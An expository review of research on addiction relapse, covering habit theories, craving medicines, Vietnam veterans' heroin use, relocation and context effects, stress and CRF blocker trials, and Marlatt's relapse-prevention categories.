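Everitt and Robbins (2005) extended the idea of automatic drug use to drug seeking. They proposed that people first take a drug because they value its effects, and that the behavior gradually becomes habitual and, in some people, compulsive. They linked this change to a shift in control from lower regions of the striatum, which include the nucleus accumbens, to upper regions involved in well-learned actions.

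Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on how much the animal currently values the outcome, and habitual if a stimulus triggers it regardless of that value. To test which it is, experimenters make the outcome less attractive and see whether the animal still works for it. Dickinson, Wood and Smith (2002) trained rats to press one lever for food and another for alcohol, then made one of the rewards unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the rats returned to the levers, with neither reward available, those averse to food pressed the food lever less, but those averse to alcohol kept pressing the alcohol lever.

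If people behave like these rats, a man could go looking for a drink even though he no longer wants one. Persuading him that alcohol is bad for him would do little good, because his habit doesn't depend on the consequences of drinking.

Hogarth (2020) argues that most addicted people do not use drugs automatically. In experiments by Hogarth and his colleagues, smokers learned that one key earned cigarettes and another earned chocolate. The researchers then lowered the value of the cigarettes by letting the smokers smoke or showing them health warnings. When the smokers chose again, without seeing what they had won, they chose the cigarette key less often, which means they were taking the value of the cigarettes into account. More dependent smokers valued cigarettes more, but they were no worse at adjusting their choices.

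Hogarth argues instead that addicted people choose drugs because they expect the drugs to help, especially when they feel bad. Drinkers and smokers tend to choose the drug more often when experimenters put them in a low mood, particularly if they say they use it to cope. On this view, the man's terrible week mattered because it made beer seem more worthwhile, and he could have decided to drink without seeing any beer.

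Outside the laboratory, evidence about mood is less consistent. *Influence of Affective Manipulations on Cigarette Craving* (2013) reports that observational studies and people's own recollections conflict on whether negative mood makes dependent smokers more motivated to smoke. A key press learned an hour ago can hardly be as habitual as a cigarette after breakfast, so Hogarth's smokers may have smoked out of habit at home even if their choices in the experiment were goal-directed.

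Experiments used as evidence for habits may themselves encourage repetition, because a rat with two levers and weeks of practice has little opportunity to do anything else. Singer and colleagues (2018) made rats solve new puzzles to get cocaine, so that no fixed routine could form, and the rats still developed signs of addiction. By contrast, Ersche and colleagues (2016) found that people addicted to cocaine were more likely than others to keep making responses that no longer earned rewards. But Hogarth objects that people may do badly on such tasks because they haven't learned the rules or aren't paying attention.

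These results count against habit as a complete explanation of addiction. They don't rule out Tiffany's narrower claim, since someone can decide to visit a neighbour who drinks and then start drinking without deciding to. To tell which steps were deliberate and which were automatic, researchers would need to know what the person was thinking when they set out and again when they started to drink.

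### Medicines that reduce craving

If craving after a cue is an important cause of drinking, medicines that reduce it should also reduce drinking. Nieto and colleagues tested this by comparing the results of 36 laboratory studies of craving with those of 139 clinical trials. Nine medicines had been through both kinds of research. These are their average effects for seven of them, in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning less craving or less heavy drinking than in the comparison group:

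| Medicine | Effect on craving after alcohol cues | Effect on heavy drinking in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Memantine | −0.45 | +0.19 |
| Olanzapine | −0.36 | +0.05 |
| Nalmefene | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| Naltrexone | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Baclofen | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| Ondansetron | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Acamprosate | +0.05 | −0.01 |

Memantine reduced craving the most, but patients who took it had, if anything, slightly more heavy drinking. Ondansetron barely affected craving, yet it reduced heavy drinking as much as nalmefene did. Across all nine medicines, Nieto and colleagues found no significant relation between a medicine's effect on craving and its effect on heavy drinking or abstinence.

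Nine medicines are too few to show that there is no relation. The estimates leaned in the expected direction, and some are very uncertain, such as the one for ondansetron and craving, which comes from a single result. Naltrexone has by far the most data, and it modestly reduces both craving and heavy drinking. Still, the comparison weakens the case for using a quick craving test to decide which medicines deserve a full trial.

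Results from a different laboratory test have matched clinical trial results more closely. The same research group had earlier compared medicines by how they changed people's responses to drinking alcohol in the laboratory. Medicines that made alcohol less stimulating and more sedating, and that reduced craving during drinking, tended to do better in clinical trials. A medicine might therefore make the man less likely to open a second bottle even if it does little to change his reaction to the sight of one.

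## Returning to old settings

When the man went home from the clinic, he returned to a familiar context with familiar cues, his neighbour's kitchen. There was also free beer there, and a companion who was drinking and wanted him to join in. He may have had little else to do in his own flat that evening, whereas the clinic had provided meals and company in the evenings.

These parts of the setting need different remedies. If the kitchen itself was the trigger, the man could see his neighbour somewhere else. If the supply of beer mattered most, the same kitchen would be fairly safe without beer. And if he drank because his evenings were empty, a new flat in another town might make things worse.

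His lapse can't show which of these mattered, because they all came back when he went home, and he lost the clinic's staff and rules at the same time. *Context, mechanisms and outcomes of a social enterprise model of residential rehabilitation* describes relapses that are similarly hard to explain. All five residents who left a rehabilitation community during the study relapsed just before or just after leaving. One had grown unhappy there and went out for a drink, while another was worrying about how to tell his mother that he was leaving. Anyone who relapsed before leaving had not yet returned to an old setting, and those who relapsed afterward had lost the community's support as well as its surroundings.

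### American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

The best-known evidence on changed settings comes from the Vietnam War. Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, describe how the US government began testing soldiers' urine for opiates in 1971 because it feared that large numbers of them would come home addicted. Soldiers who tested positive had to go through detoxification before they could leave Vietnam.

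The epidemiologist Lee Robins then studied a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive. Her team interviewed 95% of them 8–12 months after their return and obtained urine samples from 92%. In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used enough to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. After returning, 10% used heroin, 2% used it more than weekly for over a month, and just under 1% became addicted again.

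The last figure covers all returning men, most of whom had never been addicted, though people often quote it as though it described the addicted soldiers. If every man who became addicted again came from the 20% who had been addicted in Vietnam, their rate was just under 5% in the first year. Robins, Helzer and colleagues (1998), in *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam*, followed 617 men and found that about one in eight of those addicted in Vietnam became addicted again within three years.

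Many more veterans had lapses. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis* (Maddux and Desmond, 1980) cites Robins's finding that only 39% of 281 men who considered themselves addicted in Vietnam had used no narcotics in the three years after their return, so about 61% had used at least once. At the time, studies of treated heroin users in the United States showed more than 90% returning to heroin within a year. That 90% should therefore be compared with the 61%, not the 5%, although the periods differ. The veterans still did much better, especially at stopping again after they had used.

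### Why so few veterans became addicted again

The men changed countries, but they also faced a very different drug market:

| | Vietnam | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Purity of heroin | about 90% | under 10% |
| Price | $6 a day | $20 for a street bag |
| Most efficient way to use it | Smoking was easy and effective | Injection |
| Attitudes nearby | Many soldiers rejected military authority | Friends and family strongly disapproved |

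Most veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived, so lack of supply can't explain the result. Cost and purity probably mattered more. Only 9% of the soldiers who used heroin had mainly injected it, and smoking weak heroin is wasteful. To get the effect he was used to, a man would have had to pay more and start using a needle. When Robins asked the men why they had stayed away from heroin, they named fear of addiction, harm to their health, arrest and disapproval.

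Leaving the places and cues linked to heroin may also have helped. But the men also left the places where they had used cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates, and they kept using these drugs at similar rates after they came home, so a change of scene is unlikely to have been enough by itself. The comparison is imperfect because many of the men had used other drugs at home before the war, and home could have contained old cues for those drugs.

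The veterans' drinking shows what may happen when people return home to the setting where they used to drink. About one in four veterans had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before Vietnam. The share fell to one in six during their service, when the army allowed enlisted men only beer. Three years after their return, more than a third had a serious alcohol problem, and some of them were former heavy drinkers who had switched to heroin in Vietnam and then back to alcohol. At home, these men had their old drinking places but also easy access to spirits, so the effects of setting and supply can't be separated here either.

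The men's histories also mattered. *Post-Vietnam heroin use and injection by returning US veterans* (2003) studied 374 men who had used heroin in Vietnam. Most used it very occasionally or not at all after they returned. Those who went on to inject were more likely to have used opiates before the war, to have been seriously involved with heroin in Vietnam, and to live on the east or west coast. All 374 had left Vietnam, so leaving cannot explain these differences. Men on the coasts might have been more likely to inject because the heroin market there was larger, though they may also have differed in other ways.

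### How different were they from clinic patients?

In *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction*, Waldorf and Biernacki considered Robins's study the best evidence that people can recover without treatment, but warned against applying it to typical American users, who injected. Maddux and Desmond raised the same objection, comparing Robins's soldiers with their own patients in San Antonio, Texas. The patients had started using heroin at home, injected it, and had used it for a median of eight years when the study began. The soldiers had mostly smoked it for less than a year, thousands of miles from home.

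The soldiers also seem to have had fewer other problems than civilian addicts. Hampton and Vogel gave psychological tests to returning heroin users and found less mental illness and antisocial personality than other researchers had reported in civilians. *Addicted Viet Nam Veterans* (1973) found that, within the army, soldiers who volunteered for heroin treatment had longer histories of drug use and antisocial behaviour than those detected by the urine test.

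Hall and Weier report that the few Vietnam veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as patients from the federal hospital at Lexington, Kentucky. *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans* (1979) found that veterans applying for heroin treatment had a similar five-year course whether or not they had served in Vietnam. The change of setting could still have had an effect, because the clinics didn't see the men who stopped when they came home and never needed treatment.

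Robins's study is strong evidence that heroin addiction need not last, even among people who have had withdrawal symptoms. It is much weaker evidence that a man who has injected heroin in San Antonio for eight years would stop if he moved to Chicago. The soldiers also left the place where they had become addicted, while most patients go back to it.

### People who move away

Maddux and Desmond followed 248 heroin users in San Antonio who had been through hospital treatment in the 1960s. In 1979, 54 of them (22%) were abstinent and had been for at least three years. Maddux and Desmond listed moving away from the usual source of drugs among the conditions that probably helped, along with religion, probation and jobs at drug treatment agencies. In *Residence relocation inhibits opioid dependence* (1982), they reported that people in this cohort were abstinent for much more of the time when they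 lived away from San Antonio than when they lived there.

The title claims more than such a comparison can show, because people choose when to move. Suppose a man stops using heroin in March, moves to Houston for a job in May and stays abstinent there for a year. That year would count as evidence that moving helped, although he had already stopped before he moved. Comparing each person's time at home with his own time away accounts for stable differences between people, such as how severe their addiction was at the start, but not for changes in motivation, health or work that lead someone to move and also help him stop.

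Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans in August 2005 and forced many people to move. Kirk (2019), in *The association between residential relocation and re‐incarceration among drug‐dependent former prisoners*, compared people with histories of drug misuse who left Louisiana prisons before the hurricane with others who left just after it, when many could not return to their old neighbourhoods. He concluded that moving to a different area reduced the risk of going back to prison. Studying forced moves largely avoids the problem that people who choose to move may be more ready to change. But prison is an indirect measure of drug use, and the hurricane also disrupted police work and drug markets.

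Moving can also increase drug use. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2021), in *What Drives Prescription Opioid Abuse?*, studied Americans on disability insurance who moved between states. When people moved to a state where the rate of prescription opioid abuse was 3.5 percentage points higher, their probability of abuse immediately rose by 1 point, almost 30% of the difference between the states. Most of these people were not returning to an old setting, so remembered places probably had little to do with the immediate rise. Easier access to prescriptions is a more likely explanation.

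Supply can also change while people stay where they are. Maddux and Desmond describe a study by Schasre of 40 people who had used heroin briefly as teenagers. Of these, 22 seemed to have stopped mainly because heroin had become harder to get. Some had moved out of the neighbourhood, but others had lost a dealer who was arrested or left town. Hall and Weier give a larger example from Australia, where cheap, smokable heroin spread widely in the 1990s and the epidemic ended after supply fell abruptly in late 2000.

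Random assignment is the best way to account for people's choices about moving. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2012) describes a trial in Baltimore in which Michelle Tuten and colleagues tested recovery housing for people who had just completed opioid detoxification. Residents could stay only if they remained drug-free. Six months of housing and counselling improved their chances of abstinence. The trial supports offering people somewhere else to live, but it can't show how much the new place itself contributes, because a recovery house also provides abstinent housemates and a strong reason not to use drugs.

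### The place on its own

Animal experiments can isolate the effect of physical setting. In 2002, Crombag and Shaham trained rats to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, with a cue accompanying each infusion. They then moved the rats to a second setting, where pressing produced the cue but no drug, until they largely stopped pressing. When the rats returned to the first setting, their pressing increased again, although it still produced only the cue.

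This was renewal, as in the food experiment with the striped and plain chambers, but with drugs. None of the other parts of an old setting could explain it. The drug was unavailable in both places, and the rats had no companions to encourage them. They had also met the cue many times in B without the drug, so the cue's return after a long absence could not have been the trigger.

Setting A may have signalled that the drug was available again. *The Winding Road to Relapse* describes another possibility, that A made the cue worth working for again. Other experimenters have removed the cue, so that pressing did nothing in B or on the return to A, and the rats still pressed more in A. The context can therefore bring back drug seeking without a specific cue.

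Cynthia Conklin and her colleagues looked for a similar effect in smokers. In a 2008 study, they showed smokers photographs of places where people often smoke, such as bars, with no cigarettes or ashtrays in view. These pictures produced more craving than pictures of places where people rarely smoke. In 2010, they asked smokers to photograph the places where they did and did not smoke. Pictures of the smokers' own smoking places produced more craving than pictures of their non-smoking places, and more than the standard pictures.

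The photographs contained no smoking equipment, so the places themselves must have prompted some of the craving. But a photograph of someone's usual bar may also remind them of their friends or of drinking, so it isolates the physical context less well than a rat chamber does. The main outcome was reported craving, which predicts drug use only modestly.

For *Real-time tracking of neighborhood surroundings and mood in urban drug misusers* (2014), David Epstein, Kenzie Preston and others followed 27 methadone patients for 16 weeks, tracking their location by GPS and prompting them by phone at random times to rate their craving. Surprisingly, the patients reported less craving for heroin and cocaine in neighbourhoods with more drug activity and visible disorder.

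This doesn't contradict Conklin's results. The researchers had rated the areas in general rather than for each patient, but a neighbourhood with many dealers is an old setting only for someone who used to buy or use drugs there. Patients may also have avoided the risky areas on days when their craving was strong. A better test would compare each patient's craving in places where they had used drugs with their craving in similar places where they had not.

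### When an unfamiliar place is more dangerous

Shepard Siegel proposed that the body learns to counteract a drug in advance. If familiar surroundings help trigger this response, a regular user will be less protected from the same dose somewhere new. Part of his tolerance, the reduced effect of a drug after repeated use, would then depend on where he takes it.

In 1982, Siegel and colleagues gave rats increasing doses of heroin in one room and harmless injections in another. They then gave each rat a single, much larger dose. About a third of the rats died if they received it in the room where they usually got heroin, compared with about two-thirds in the other room. Among rats that had never had heroin, almost all died. Previous exposure to heroin therefore protected the rats in both rooms, but much more in the room where they usually got it.

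Siegel later interviewed ten people who had survived heroin overdoses, and seven described something unusual about the circumstances. That fits the rat results, but ten survivors without a comparison group are weak evidence. People who use heroin in an unfamiliar place may also have bought it from an unfamiliar dealer and misjudged its strength.

*Health risk associated with residential relocation among people who inject drugs* reports that, among participants in Los Angeles and San Francisco, 17% of those who had relocated in the past 30 days reported an overdose, compared with 7% of those who had not. But 28% of those who had relocated had done so more than nine times that month, which looks more like displacement than a fresh start. People who had relocated were also more likely to be severely short of food and less likely to be in drug treatment, so unfamiliar places may explain only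 a small part of the difference in overdoses.

The advice to change surroundings therefore needs a warning for opioid users. Moving away may reduce the chance of a lapse, but a lapse in an unfamiliar place may be more likely to kill. Going back to a familiar place is not safe either, because abstinence also lowers tolerance. Two of the five people who left the rehabilitation community nearly died of overdoses on the day they left.

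Some people can avoid an old setting without moving far or coping alone. *It feels like I'm coming to a friend's house* describes a Vancouver clinic that gives patients prescribed opioids to inject. The clinic is away from the downtown streets where many of them used to take drugs. Patients valued the distance, and some did not want to switch to a downtown clinic even when staff offered them transport.

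## Stress as a trigger of relapse

Moving to another town would not have protected the man from a stressful event such as a letter from his bank. His body may have responded to the letter with a faster heartbeat and more of the hormone cortisol, and he may have felt frightened or overwhelmed. Researchers use "stress" for the event, the bodily response and the feeling, and a study may measure only one of them.

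In animal research, stress usually means an event the animal is exposed to. Mantsch, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Stress-Induced Reinstatement of Drug Seeking*, define it as forced exposure to something the animal would normally avoid. For people, they cite a definition in which stress occurs when demands exceed the person's ability to cope.

How stressed people feel doesn't always match their stress hormone levels. *Sex differences in stress-modulated cocaine vulnerability* describes research in which cocaine users took the Trier Social Stress Test, which involves public speaking and mental arithmetic in front of judges. Those who felt more stressed also craved cocaine more, but neither their stress ratings nor their craving correlated with their cortisol levels. Measuring cortisol alone would not have detected the stress associated with craving.

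### The HPA axis and CRF in the brain

*Interaction Between Stress and Addiction* describes the main hormonal response to stress, which runs through the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal (HPA) axis. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), which makes the nearby pituitary gland release a second hormone, ACTH, into the blood. ACTH makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, release cortisol, or corticosterone in rats. Cortisol acts on organs throughout the body. It also suppresses the release of CRF and ACTH, which ends the response.

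CRF also carries signals between brain cells in the extended amygdala, a group of regions involved in fear and anxiety. According to *Treatment of Alcohol Dependence With Drug Antagonists of the Stress Response*, this system becomes overactive during alcohol withdrawal, and drugs that block CRF reduce withdrawal anxiety in animals. The system works separately from the HPA axis, so a blood test for cortisol may be a poor measure of its activity.

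### Foot shock and drug seeking

Shaham and Stewart (1995) began the research on foot shock and relapse. They let rats press a lever for heroin 12 hours a day for 12 days. After one to two weeks of extinction, they gave the rats about 15 half-second shocks over ten minutes, just before a test session. The shocks made the rats press the lever again, although no heroin followed. Shocks still had this effect after another four to six weeks without the drug.

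Erb and colleagues got the same result with cocaine in 1996, and later experimenters extended it to alcohol, nicotine and methamphetamine. Erb and colleagues also introduced a procedure in which rats spend several hours in the chamber before the shocks, because a rat that is already tense from handling tends to freeze when shocked and can't press the lever.

Although stress counts as a separate trigger from cues and contexts, its effect may depend on them. Mantsch and colleagues describe an experiment in which shocks restored heroin seeking when rats received them in the chamber where they used to take the drug, but not in an unfamiliar one. In another, shocks restored cocaine seeking only if pressing the lever still turned on the cue that used to accompany cocaine. Shaham and Stewart had suggested that stress makes drug cues attractive again, which would explain both results. If people respond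 in the same way, stress might be more likely to cause relapse in a place where they used to take drugs than in a clinic.

The effect has other limits:

- Shocks had no effect one day after rats stopped taking heroin. They had most effect after 6 or 12 days, and some after 66.
- They work more reliably in rats that had 6–11 hours of daily access to a drug than in rats that had one or two.
- In early studies, shocks did not restore seeking of ordinary food pellets or sugar. *Blockade of Orexin Receptors in the Posterior Paraventricular Nucleus of the Thalamus* reports that they did restore seeking of sweetened condensed milk, so the effect is not unique to drugs.
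- Some stressors don't work. In *Individual Vulnerability to Stress Is Associated With Increased Demand for Intravenous Heroin*, a short series of forced swims did not restore heroin seeking, but drug cues did.

Many later experiments replaced shocks with yohimbine, the anxiety-producing drug, because its effects are stronger and more consistent. Mantsch and colleagues doubt that these experiments test the effects of stress. In 2014, Chen and colleagues found that yohimbine made rats press a lever that had never delivered food or a drug, as long as pressing produced a tone and a light. The rats also came to slightly prefer a place where they had received yohimbine, whereas animals usually avoid places where they were distressed.

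### Hormones in the blood or CRF in the brain?

To test whether stress hormones in the blood caused the renewed drug seeking, experimenters removed rats' adrenal glands so that shocks could no longer raise corticosterone. The shocks still restored drug seeking. With cocaine, this effect required a normal background level of corticosterone, but not the rise that stress usually causes.

Manipulating CRF in the brain had much clearer effects. Injections of CRF into the brain's fluid-filled spaces restored heroin, cocaine and alcohol seeking without shock, and drugs that block CRF reduced the effect of shocks. Erb and Stewart traced part of the effect to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region of the extended amygdala. Blocking CRF there reduced the effect of shocks on cocaine seeking, but blocking it in the neighbouring central amygdala made no difference.

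Noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that raises alertness, is also involved. Clonidine, lofexidine and guanfacine reduce its release, and all three reduce stress-induced drug seeking in rats. Brown and colleagues tested whether noradrenaline acts before or after CRF by injecting one to restore cocaine seeking while interfering with the other. A CRF blocker reduced the effect of injected noradrenaline, but clonidine did not stop the effect of injected CRF. So stress appears to raise noradrenaline, which then acts through CRF.

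Blood hormones may matter more when stress is mild. Shocks that were too weak on their own to restore cocaine seeking still made rats respond more strongly to cocaine cues and to a small dose of cocaine. After experimenters removed the rats' adrenal glands, mild stress no longer boosted the effect of the dose.

### Stress scripts and later drinking

In 1999, Rajita Sinha and colleagues introduced a way to study stress and craving in patients. A patient describes a stressful event from their own life, and the researchers turn it into a short script. The patient later listens to the script while imagining the scene, and on other occasions listens to a neutral script or one about drug use. The researchers record craving, anxiety, and bodily responses such as cortisol. Mantsch and colleagues report that stress scripts raise all of these, as do the Trier test and injections of CRF.

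*How Does Stress Lead to Risk of Alcohol Relapse?* reports on alcohol patients who had taken part in such studies during five weeks of inpatient treatment. Researchers met with 86–96% of them at each follow-up, 14, 30, 90 and 180 days after discharge. Patients who had craved alcohol more after the stress script drank on more days in the first 90 days and had more drinks in total.

These outcomes measure how much patients drank, not how soon they relapsed. Mantsch and colleagues, whose review also covers cocaine patients, conclude that laboratory stress responses predict relapse "to some degree".

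The script experiments are good evidence that stress raises craving, because the researchers control which script a patient hears. The follow-up results are weaker evidence that stress causes relapse, because severe addiction could explain both the craving and the later drinking.

### Two trials of CRF blockers

CRF acts on two main types of receptor, and the drugs that worked best in rats block one of them, CRF1. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested two such drugs in alcohol-dependent patients.

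In *The corticotropin releasing hormone-1 (CRH1) receptor antagonist pexacerfont in alcohol dependence*, Kwako, Spagnolo and colleagues (2014) tested pexacerfont in 54 anxious patients who had just completed withdrawal treatment. CRH is another name for CRF. The patients took either a placebo or pexacerfont, at 300 mg a day for a week and then 100 mg a day for 23 days, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. Pexacerfont had no effect on anxiety, on craving after stress or alcohol cues, or on brain responses to alcohol-related and emotional material.

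The dose of pexacerfont was probably high enough. Kwako and colleagues gave the same doses to ten other patients and measured the drug in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The levels implied that the drug occupied close to 90% of CRF1 receptors. But pexacerfont detaches from the receptor quickly, and the researchers suggested that a drug that stays attached longer might work.

Verucerfont is a slower drug of this kind. In *The CRF1 Antagonist Verucerfont in Anxious Alcohol-Dependent Women*, Schwandt, Cortes and colleagues (2016) gave 39 women either 350 mg a day or a placebo for three weeks. They tested the HPA axis by giving dexamethasone, a synthetic steroid, followed by CRF. Unlike pexacerfont, verucerfont strongly blocked the hormonal response, but it did not change craving. The women taking it were also more likely to drop out.

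*Anti-stress neuropharmacological mechanisms and targets for addiction treatment* lists GSK561679 as a third failed CRF1 blocker, which did not reduce anxiety in a laboratory test. But the registry entry for the verucerfont trial, *CRF1 Antagonist GSK561679 in Alcoholism*, shows that GSK561679 is the company code for verucerfont. The drug also had little or no effect on post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Healio's *CRHR1 antagonist ineffective for PTSD in women* (2016).

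### Why did they fail?

The choice of patients is a poor explanation for the lack of benefit in the two trials. *Interaction between corticotropin-releasing factor, orexin, and dynorphin in the infralimbic cortex* reports that CRF1 blockers reduce drinking in alcohol-dependent rodents but mostly not in others. Both trials enrolled people who were anxious and dependent on alcohol, so these patients should have benefited if the rodent results applied to people.

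The choice of outcome is a more serious problem. Both trials measured craving during a hospital study, and neither tested whether blocking CRF reduced relapse after patients went home. Craving is a poor guide to whether a medicine works, as Nieto and colleagues showed when they compared nine alcohol medicines. The trials did test whether blocking CRF reduces stress-induced craving, as supporters of the theory had also expected it to.

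The trials were also small. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations with pexacerfont and 0.9 with verucerfont. Naltrexone, which helps some patients, reduces craving after alcohol cues by only 0.24 standard deviations. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trials could easily have missed one as small as naltrexone's.

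It is also uncertain how well verucerfont blocked CRF in the extended amygdala, the relevant region. The pituitary lies outside the barrier that keeps many drugs out of the brain, so a drug can block the HPA response without reaching that region. Schwandt and colleagues found that verucerfont weakened the right amygdala's response to unpleasant material, which suggests that it reached the brain. However, it strengthened the response to alcohol cues in some regions.

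A difference between species could explain the failure even if the trials were sound. *Stress as a Risk Factor for Substance Use Disorders* cites a study in which a CRF blocker did not reduce cocaine use in monkeys, although such drugs had reduced it in rats. The stressors also differ, with rats getting physical shocks and patients remembering an argument or speaking in public. CRF might matter much less for worries about money or family than for physical threats.

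The theory may also be wrong about how important CRF is in human addiction. Mantsch and colleagues call the pexacerfont result "particularly disappointing" because so many laboratories had reached the same conclusion with different drugs and methods. But nearly all of that evidence came from rats and mice, and repeating an experiment in rats can't show that the result applies to people. The trials can't distinguish a species difference from a mistaken theory, though the distinction matters little to a doctor deciding what to prescribe. *Don't stress about CRF* concludes that CRF1 blockers have a narrower use than researchers had hoped, but mentions some suggestive clinical findings on food craving.

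### Medicines that act on noradrenaline

Medicines that act on noradrenaline have done better. Most of them reduce its release, while prazosin blocks one of its receptors. Mantsch and colleagues review these studies:

| Medicine | People studied | Craving | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofexidine, 2.4 mg a day | Opioid users taking naltrexone | Lower after stress and cues | not given |
| Clonidine, 0.1 or 0.2 mg | Cocaine users | Lower after stress and cues | not given |
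| Clonidine, up to 0.3 mg a day | 118 heroin users taking buprenorphine | Lower in general and after stress | First lapse after 35 days instead of 25 |
| Guanfacine, 3 mg a day | Smokers | Lower after stress | Less smoking after stress in the laboratory |
| Guanfacine, 2 or 3 mg a day | Cocaine users | Cocaine craving lower in women but not in men | not given |
| Guanfacine, 2 mg once | Cocaine users | No effect | not given |
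| Guanfacine, 1 mg a day | Opioid users taking naltrexone, 75 per group | Lower | No effect on relapse |
| Prazosin, 16 mg a day | Alcohol users | Lower after stress | not given |

The heroin trial, by Kowalczyk and colleagues (2014), is the most useful because it followed patients in their ordinary lives. Patients first had to become abstinent, with rewards for negative drug tests, and then took clonidine or a placebo for 14 weeks. The researchers counted any positive or missed urine test as a lapse, and consecutive lapses as a relapse. Clonidine delayed the first lapse by ten days but made no difference to relapse once a patient had lapsed.

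Mantsch and colleagues describe this as a reduction in "stress-induced" lapses, but the trial counted every lapse, whatever its cause, as well as tests that patients missed for other reasons. Clonidine might have delayed lapses by reducing craving in general.

In the table's largest study of guanfacine, which lasted six months, patients who took it relapsed as often as the others. Mantsch and colleagues think the study's 1 mg dose was too low, since the successful laboratory studies used about 3 mg. But patients still reported less stress and craving at 1 mg, so here too a medicine reduced craving without reducing relapse.

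The human results also don't fit the order of events in rats. If stress acts through noradrenaline and then CRF, a CRF blocker should work wherever clonidine does, because it interrupts the same chain at a later point. In people, the CRF blockers reduced craving in neither trial, but clonidine and similar drugs reduced it in several studies. These drugs may work in people by another route, such as making them calmer. They also reduce craving after drug cues in people, whereas in most rat experiments they reduced only the effect of stress. Mantsch and colleagues suggest that drug cues are themselves stressful for people, which would make the difference less surprising.

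### Does stress cause relapse?

In rats, some stressors cause renewed drug seeking, and the effect depends on the surroundings. The human evidence is less direct. The closest tests are a few laboratory experiments that let people use or earn a drug. In the guanfacine study, stress made smokers smoke more. Yohimbine, which produces a stress-like state in people, made opioid users work harder for an opioid when they could have had money instead. These experiments measured drug use or drug seeking over a short period, in people who had not necessarily been trying to stay abstinent.

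Stress may also contribute to a relapse without being enough to cause it alone. Caccamise, Van Newenhizen and Mantsch (2021), in *Neurochemical Mechanisms and Neurocircuitry Underlying the Contribution of Stress to Cocaine Seeking*, distinguish stressors that trigger cocaine use directly from those that make other triggers more powerful. A man who relapses when offered a beer during a terrible week might have got through the week without the offer, or refused the beer in a better week. A patient asked afterwards what caused a lapse will probably mention only the stress or only the offer.

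It is well established that stress can raise craving. Stress probably also contributes to some relapses, although nobody has shown how many. No trial in people has shown that blocking corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) prevents relapse, and the two trials in alcohol-dependent patients give little reason to expect that it would.

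## High-risk situations and relapse-prevention therapy

In the 1970s, the psychologist Alan Marlatt built a theory of relapse from patients' explanations of their lapses. Such explanations may leave out some causes, but they are often the only evidence a clinician has. Marlatt and his colleagues, notably Judith Gordon, used the theory to develop relapse-prevention therapy, which teaches patients to recognise and cope with situations in which they are likely to lapse.

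### Sorting accounts of the first drink

Marlatt collected the explanations after a study of aversion therapy, which tries to put people off alcohol by pairing it with something unpleasant. Marlatt, Parks and Witkiewitz (2002), in *Clinical Guidelines for Implementing Relapse Prevention Therapy*, report that 48 of the 65 patients drank within three months of the end of treatment. Interviewers asked these patients to describe the situation in which they took the first drink and to give their main reason for it. They also asked which thoughts or feelings, and which outside events, had set off the desire to drink. (A later account, Marlatt and Witkiewitz (2005), in *Relapse Prevention for Alcohol and Drug Problems*, gives the sample as 70 men.)

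Marlatt sorted the answers into eight categories, and later studies extended the system to smoking and heroin. In the final version, a lapse is "interpersonal" if other people had a significant influence on it, and "intrapersonal-environmental" if they did not:

| Class | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrapersonal-environmental | Negative emotional states | Boredom, anger or worry about money |
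| Intrapersonal-environmental | Negative physical states | Withdrawal, pain or tiredness |
| Intrapersonal-environmental | Positive emotional states | Drinking to enjoy a holiday more |
| Intrapersonal-environmental | Testing personal control | Having one drink to see what happens |
| Intrapersonal-environmental | Temptations or urges | Passing a bar, or a craving out of the blue |
| Interpersonal | Conflict | An argument with a relative |
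| Interpersonal | Social pressure | An offer of a drink, or company that is drinking |
| Interpersonal | Positive emotional states | Drinking to enjoy a party more |

Some categories have subcategories. For example, coders have to separate anger and frustration from other negative emotions, and urges that arise near a drug cue from those that don't.

In the original sample, 37% of the men gave a negative emotional state as the main trigger. *Relapse Prevention* (Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt, 1999) reports that negative emotional states and conflict together accounted for more than half of relapse episodes, and social pressure for more than 20%. If these figures describe the same set of lapses, conflict accounted for at least 13%.

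Assigning a lapse to one category takes judgement, because a lapse can fit several. Suppose the man from the clinic tells an interviewer: "It had been a terrible week, and I'd had a letter from the bank. I was bored at home, so when my neighbour asked me in, I went. He was having a beer and he put one in front of me." Boredom and worry about money are negative emotional states, the beer in front of him is a temptation, and the neighbour's offer is social pressure.

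Marlatt's rules limit the temptation category to cases in which other people played no part. A coder who thinks the neighbour influenced the man should therefore choose an interpersonal category, probably social pressure. But another person's presence isn't enough by itself, so if the man had mentioned the neighbour but not the offer, the coder would have had to guess how much the neighbour mattered. And if the man had named the bank's letter as his main reason, a second coder could reasonably have chosen negative emotion. Whichever category they choose, the other causes aren't counted.

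Two raters classified 20 of the original descriptions and agreed on 19 (95%). With so few descriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly have been as low as 75%.

Even if every lapse were coded correctly, researchers could not tell from the shares alone how much each situation raises the risk of a lapse. If 37% of lapses follow a bad mood, but people trying to stay sober are in a bad mood 37% of the time, bad moods carry no extra risk. To check this, researchers also need records of the times when people didn't lapse, which they can get by asking people to report on their day as it happens.

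### How a lapse becomes a relapse

In Marlatt's model, a high-risk situation is one that threatens a person's sense of control over abstinence, and whether it leads to a lapse depends mostly on how the person responds. Someone who copes, by leaving or by refusing the drink, gains self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to handle such a situation, and is less likely to lapse next time. Someone who doesn't cope loses confidence, and is likely to use the drug if they also expect it to help, for example by calming them down.

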